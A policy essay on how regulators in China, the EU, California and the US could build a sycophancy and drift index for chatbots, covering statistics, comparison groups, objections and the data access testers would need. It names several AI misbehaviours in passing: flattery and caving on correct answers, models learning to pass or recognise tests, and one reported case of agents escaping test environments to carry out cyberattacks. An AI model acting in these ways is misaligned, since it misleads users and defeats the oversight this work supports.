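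China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, describe something close to sycophancy. They forbid providers from catering excessively to users in ways that induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage real relationships. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the rules cover only services with ongoing emotional interaction, which leaves out work assistants and question answering. It is therefore unclear how they treat a general chatbot that some people use as a companion. The legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026) also find that the definitions need work.

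Chinese providers must assess the safety of their services at launch, when new technology greatly changes the service, and when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. According to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the rules, the assessments must cover a list of items including training data, users in crisis, hours of use and complaints, but the list does not include the rate of over-catering replies. Provincial officials review the written reports every year, but reviewing an old report produces no new measurements.

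The EU AI Act bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's decisions in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A high sycophancy score alone would not establish manipulation, impairment or harm. The Act's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models is closer to repeated measurement, since signatories with the most advanced models must assess the risk of harmful manipulation, and they update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. But signatories choose their own tests, and the Code focuses mainly on strategic manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers, which does not describe everyday flattery well.

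California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, is mostly about suicide and self-harm. Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health* summarizes the annual report that operators must file from July 2027. The report contains two descriptions of company protocols and one number, how many times the operator referred users to a crisis service. That number would double if a product's users doubled and nothing else changed. It could also rise because the operator got better at noticing distress.

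An earlier version of the bill would have produced better data. According to a California Assembly analysis, it would have required tracking how often suicidal thoughts came up, whether the user or the chatbot raised them, and publishing summaries of outside audits. Lawmakers dropped these requirements, along with a ban on reward systems that foster addictive engagement.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has asked for the most detailed evidence. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they check companion chatbots for harm, especially to children and teenagers. The *Order to File a Special Report* covers the period from January 2022. For the first version of each product and every materially different update, a company must give the release date, the problems it looked for, its metrics and thresholds, the fixes it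 rejected and the job title of whoever approved the release.

These answers could provide a history of each product's behaviour, but only where the company ran the tests. OpenAI, for example, had not tested for sycophancy before the April 2025 update. The companies' metrics will also differ, and the FTC will publish confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, expects to release the report in 2027. Such studies usually take about five years, and Ferguson told MLex that the agency had kept the list of companies short so that the report would not describe an industry that no longer exists.

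### Choosing whom to question

The FTC based its inquiry partly on media reports that companies had released AI companions without adequate checks, according to its *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process*. Reporters are good at finding serious cases, but their stories can't show whether a competitor's product behaves the same way. With an index, officials could see whether a behaviour is limited to one company, which they could then question, or common to most, which would justify an industry-wide study.

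Regulators would have to expect false alarms. Testing twelve developers' models on four traits gives 48 comparisons with the previous round. If no model had changed and each comparison had a 5% risk of a false alarm, a regulator would see 48 × 0.05 = 2.4 false alarms on average. Retesting each flagged result with new questions would cut that average to 2.4 × 0.05 = 0.12, provided the two tests' errors are independent. A retest costs far less than an investigation, so it should come first.

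A regulator's panel would also need different members. Only five of the 13 companies that received the attorneys general's letter (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) are among the 12 developers proposed for the panel. The other eight recipients include Character Technologies, Chai AI and Replika, whose companion products are a main target of the new rules. Some companion apps may run on another company's model, so the panel should test both the app and the model it runs on. Dong and Wang likewise want China to separate the duties of direct and indirect providers.

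A sycophancy index would be little help in some inquiries. In September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and others over risks to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) links the growing concern to incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments and carried out cyberattacks. How a model behaves towards users has no obvious bearing on such incidents.

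### Checking what developers claim

A developer that advertises a less sycophantic model has made a testable claim. Ferguson plans to apply existing law on deception and false advertising to chatbots, and expects the companies' answers to help the FTC judge whether their statements about their products are false. In a similar case, Workado settled with the agency over allegedly false claims that its software could distinguish AI-written text from human writing.

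After the GPT-4o incident, outsiders had no such check. Four former technologists at US agencies wrote in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) that OpenAI had published only summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. They wanted to know how the update and earlier models had scored on OpenAI's internal metrics, and what threshold a model had to meet before release. OpenAI has since published some sycophancy rates, but they come from its own tests.

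An index would rarely settle such a dispute alone. Suppose a company calls its new model "less sycophantic", and the panel finds that unearned praise fell by 6 points while caving to objections rose by 4. Whether the claim misleads people depends on what they think "sycophantic" means, and a regulator would have to find that out from consumers. Separate scores for the two behaviors would at least show which part of the claim is true.

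A proposed FTC policy could give some of these scores more legal weight. In July 2026 the agency sought comments on treating a company's distortion of its model's answers for undisclosed ideological ends as deception (FTC, 2026). Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) describes the principle more broadly, as steering a model away from a correct answer without telling users. Training for user approval can have that effect, so evidence that a model abandons correct answers might become relevant. Applying the policy this way would be a stretch, because the agency's stated concern is ideology and a company may never have intended its model to give in to users. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would also let companies avoid a deception claim by truthfully stating what else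 the model is designed to do.

### Watching for changes after release

Annual or six-monthly reports are too infrequent to catch many changes, such as GPT-5's two-month reversal. A regulator could add a small weekly test of the main apps between full rounds.

Such a test could detect only large jumps. With 100 independent replies before a change and 100 after, it would catch a rise in sycophancy from 10% to 30% about 95% of the time. Catching a rise from 10% to 13% even 80% of the time would take about 1,800 replies each time. If a developer withdraws an update after three days, a weekly test also has only about a 3 in 7 chance of running while the update is live.

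Users may always notice obvious failures before a regulator does, but the regulator has a better chance of finding slow changes that nobody complains about. The full panel is more useful than the weekly test for finding these changes because it has enough questions to detect a few points of drift over several releases.

China's rules already require providers to monitor safety throughout a service's life, including upgrades, and to keep logs. But a provider could meet a monitoring request by counting complaints. To find out whether a service caters to its users more than before, officials will have to ask providers to run the same behavioural test before and after each upgrade.

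### Judging whether a rule changed behaviour

Suppose sycophancy falls after a new rule takes effect. It might have fallen anyway, because models were becoming more capable or because users had tired of flattery. To estimate the rule's effect, a researcher needs developers or markets that the rule does not cover:

effect of the rule = change where the rule applies − change where it does not

In an invented example, six companion services covered by a rule reduce over-catering from 40% of replies to 28%. Six services outside the rule go from 35% to 27%. A simple before-and-after comparison credits the rule with a fall of 12 points, but the estimated effect is

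(28 − 40) − (27 − 35) = −4 points

Even this may be chance. If the changes vary between services with a standard deviation of 5 points, then

standard error = 5 × √(1/6 + 1/6) ≈ 2.89

95% interval = −4 ± 2.23 × 2.89 ≈ −10.4 to 2.4

The interval includes zero. The calculation also assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the rule. Several rounds of earlier data would help test that assumption, since groups that were already moving apart make a poor comparison.

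China's rules are the most promising case because they exclude whole kinds of service, which could serve as a comparison group. Latham & Watkins also think the rules are unlikely to reach providers based abroad, who could form a second. But companies may have started to adapt well before July 2026. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (2026), Singer and Sheehan date the public draft to the last days of 2025, so a clean baseline has to come from before then. The rules apply to the services people use, and researchers can no longer run the 2025 apps, though they can still run the 2025 versions of open-weight Chinese models.

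The rule may also change the services it excludes. If a company uses one model for its companion app and its work assistant, retraining the model for the app also alters the assistant. Suppose the rule indirectly lowered over-catering by 3 points in the comparison group. The study would then report an effect of −4 points on companion services when the true effect was −7.

This problem may be unavoidable for the EU rules, because large developers tend to release the same models in Europe and elsewhere. Tests in Paris and New York would find no difference whether the rules had changed nothing or had changed the model everywhere. American state laws are easier to compare in principle, because at least seven states had restricted how chatbots interact with minors by June 2026, according to MLex, and not all in the same way. But a company may find it easier to change its product for the whole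 country, and comparing states would then not reveal the effect.

### Harm and the right amount of warmth

An average cannot prove that a product harmed a particular person. MLex counted at least 20 wrongful death cases against AI companies. A court hearing one of them needs the conversation, the version of the product in use that day, and evidence that the product contributed to the death. Whether a model encourages delusions in 2% of tests or 40%, that rate doesn't establish whether it did so in that conversation. An index could still support a case, since much lower scores for competitors' models would suggest that a safer design was feasible.

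Even when a harm affects a whole population, officials have to know which behaviour causes it. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) summarises experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which people discussed political issues with a chatbot. A version told to validate their beliefs made their attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and raised their certainty by 4.04. The effect on extremity came mainly from one-sided facts, and the agreeable and disagreeable versions did not differ when they gave no facts. A regulator worried about polarisation could therefore see flattery scores fall and miss that chatbots were still presenting one-sided facts.

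Measurement also cannot determine how warm a model should be. Comparing models with people shows how people behave, but whether a chatbot should behave the same way is a matter of values. China's rules encourage using human-like services to keep older people company but ban excessive catering to users. Officials have to decide when companionship becomes excessive catering, and people may reasonably want different limits for a lonely pensioner and a 15-year-old.

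### Objections to an official index

Some critics would see any of this as interference in a product choice. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) recalls that in 1978 the FTC proposed limits on advertising sugary food to children on television. The Washington Post's editorial board mocked the plan as the work of a "great national nanny", and Congress cut back the agency's powers. An agency that ruled on how friendly a chatbot may be could face the same reaction. Users also have some claim to the tone they like, and people in Rathje's experiments enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots more.

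This is a good argument against a legal limit on warmth, but a weaker one against publishing measurements, which let people choose with more information. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, opposes blanket bans and content restrictions but favours transparency and targeted safeguards. Still, a league table puts pressure on companies even without a law. A public index should therefore report warmth without ranking it, and keep rankings for behaviour that few people would defend, such as abandoning a correct answer.

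Developers will also train their models to score well on any published measure. That is what regulators want when it leads a company that had never tested for caving to reduce it, but a model may also learn to pass the test without improving elsewhere. Regulators can reduce this risk by keeping test questions private and by pairing each score with another that would worsen if a developer took a shortcut. A fall in praise should be reported beside the rate of needless criticism, and a fall in caving beside the rate at which models correct their own mistakes.

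A drift index should not start with a pass mark, because the measurements are still imprecise and a pass mark would encourage developers to tune their models to the test. If a model had to score below 10% to remain on sale, a developer whose model scored 11% would have a strong reason to do this. It would have less reason if a high score only led officials to ask questions.

A single score is also likely to favour the culture of whoever designs it. Political rules differ between countries too. China's rules forbid content that goes against "socialist core values", whereas the FTC's proposal treats undisclosed ideological steering as possible deception. An answer that complies with China's rules could therefore be evidence of deception under the FTC's proposal. An international index would work better if it didn't score the content of political answers. Testers could instead ask the same question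 with and without the user's stated opinion, and record whether the answer moves towards that opinion. Local graders would still need to judge warmth or tact.

Finally, public bodies may lack the access this work requires. They need less than people often assume, since anyone can buy API access and open an ordinary app account. The UK's AI Security Institute has already helped run Petri on several companies' models. But public bodies can answer some questions only with developers' cooperation or a legal order.

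### The access that would help most

| Access | What it would allow |
|---|---|
| Dated notice of changes to a model, its system prompt or its routing | Matching a jump in scores to its cause |
| Dated versions of the models used in apps | Repeating a test on a model known to be the same |
| Old models, kept available to approved testers | Adding a new test to past releases |
| Monthly use of each product and model version | Estimating what the average user meets |
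| Rates measured in real conversations, with personal details removed | Checking whether models behave differently in tests |

The FTC's order covers part of this list by requiring the dates of each model, the system prompts and memories that shape its replies, and monthly numbers of active users. But companies supply these records only once, after the fact, and outside researchers may never see them broken down by company. An ongoing duty to give notice of changes would be more useful for tracking drift, and need not reveal trade secrets. If a company disclosed that its system prompt changed on 3 March, researchers would know when to retest, even without seeing the new wording.

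Keeping old models is the most demanding item because it takes storage and computing power, and an old model may have the faults that led the developer to replace it. Developers could address both concerns by running retired models only for approved testers, for a few weeks in each round. Keeping each model available for two years would cover four six-monthly rounds, so testers could apply a new test to several generations at once. This is compatible with the attorneys general's demand for recall procedures, as long as recalled models stay closed to the public.

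Real conversations raise the hardest privacy questions, but a regulator does not need to read them. The regulator could give each developer the same rubric and anchor transcripts, have the developer score a random sample of its own traffic, and send an auditor to check the procedure. If sycophancy fell in the panel's tests but stayed level in the traffic, the models might have learned to recognise the tests, or users might have begun to ask for different things. Officials could compare conversations on the same topics before deciding which explanation was right.
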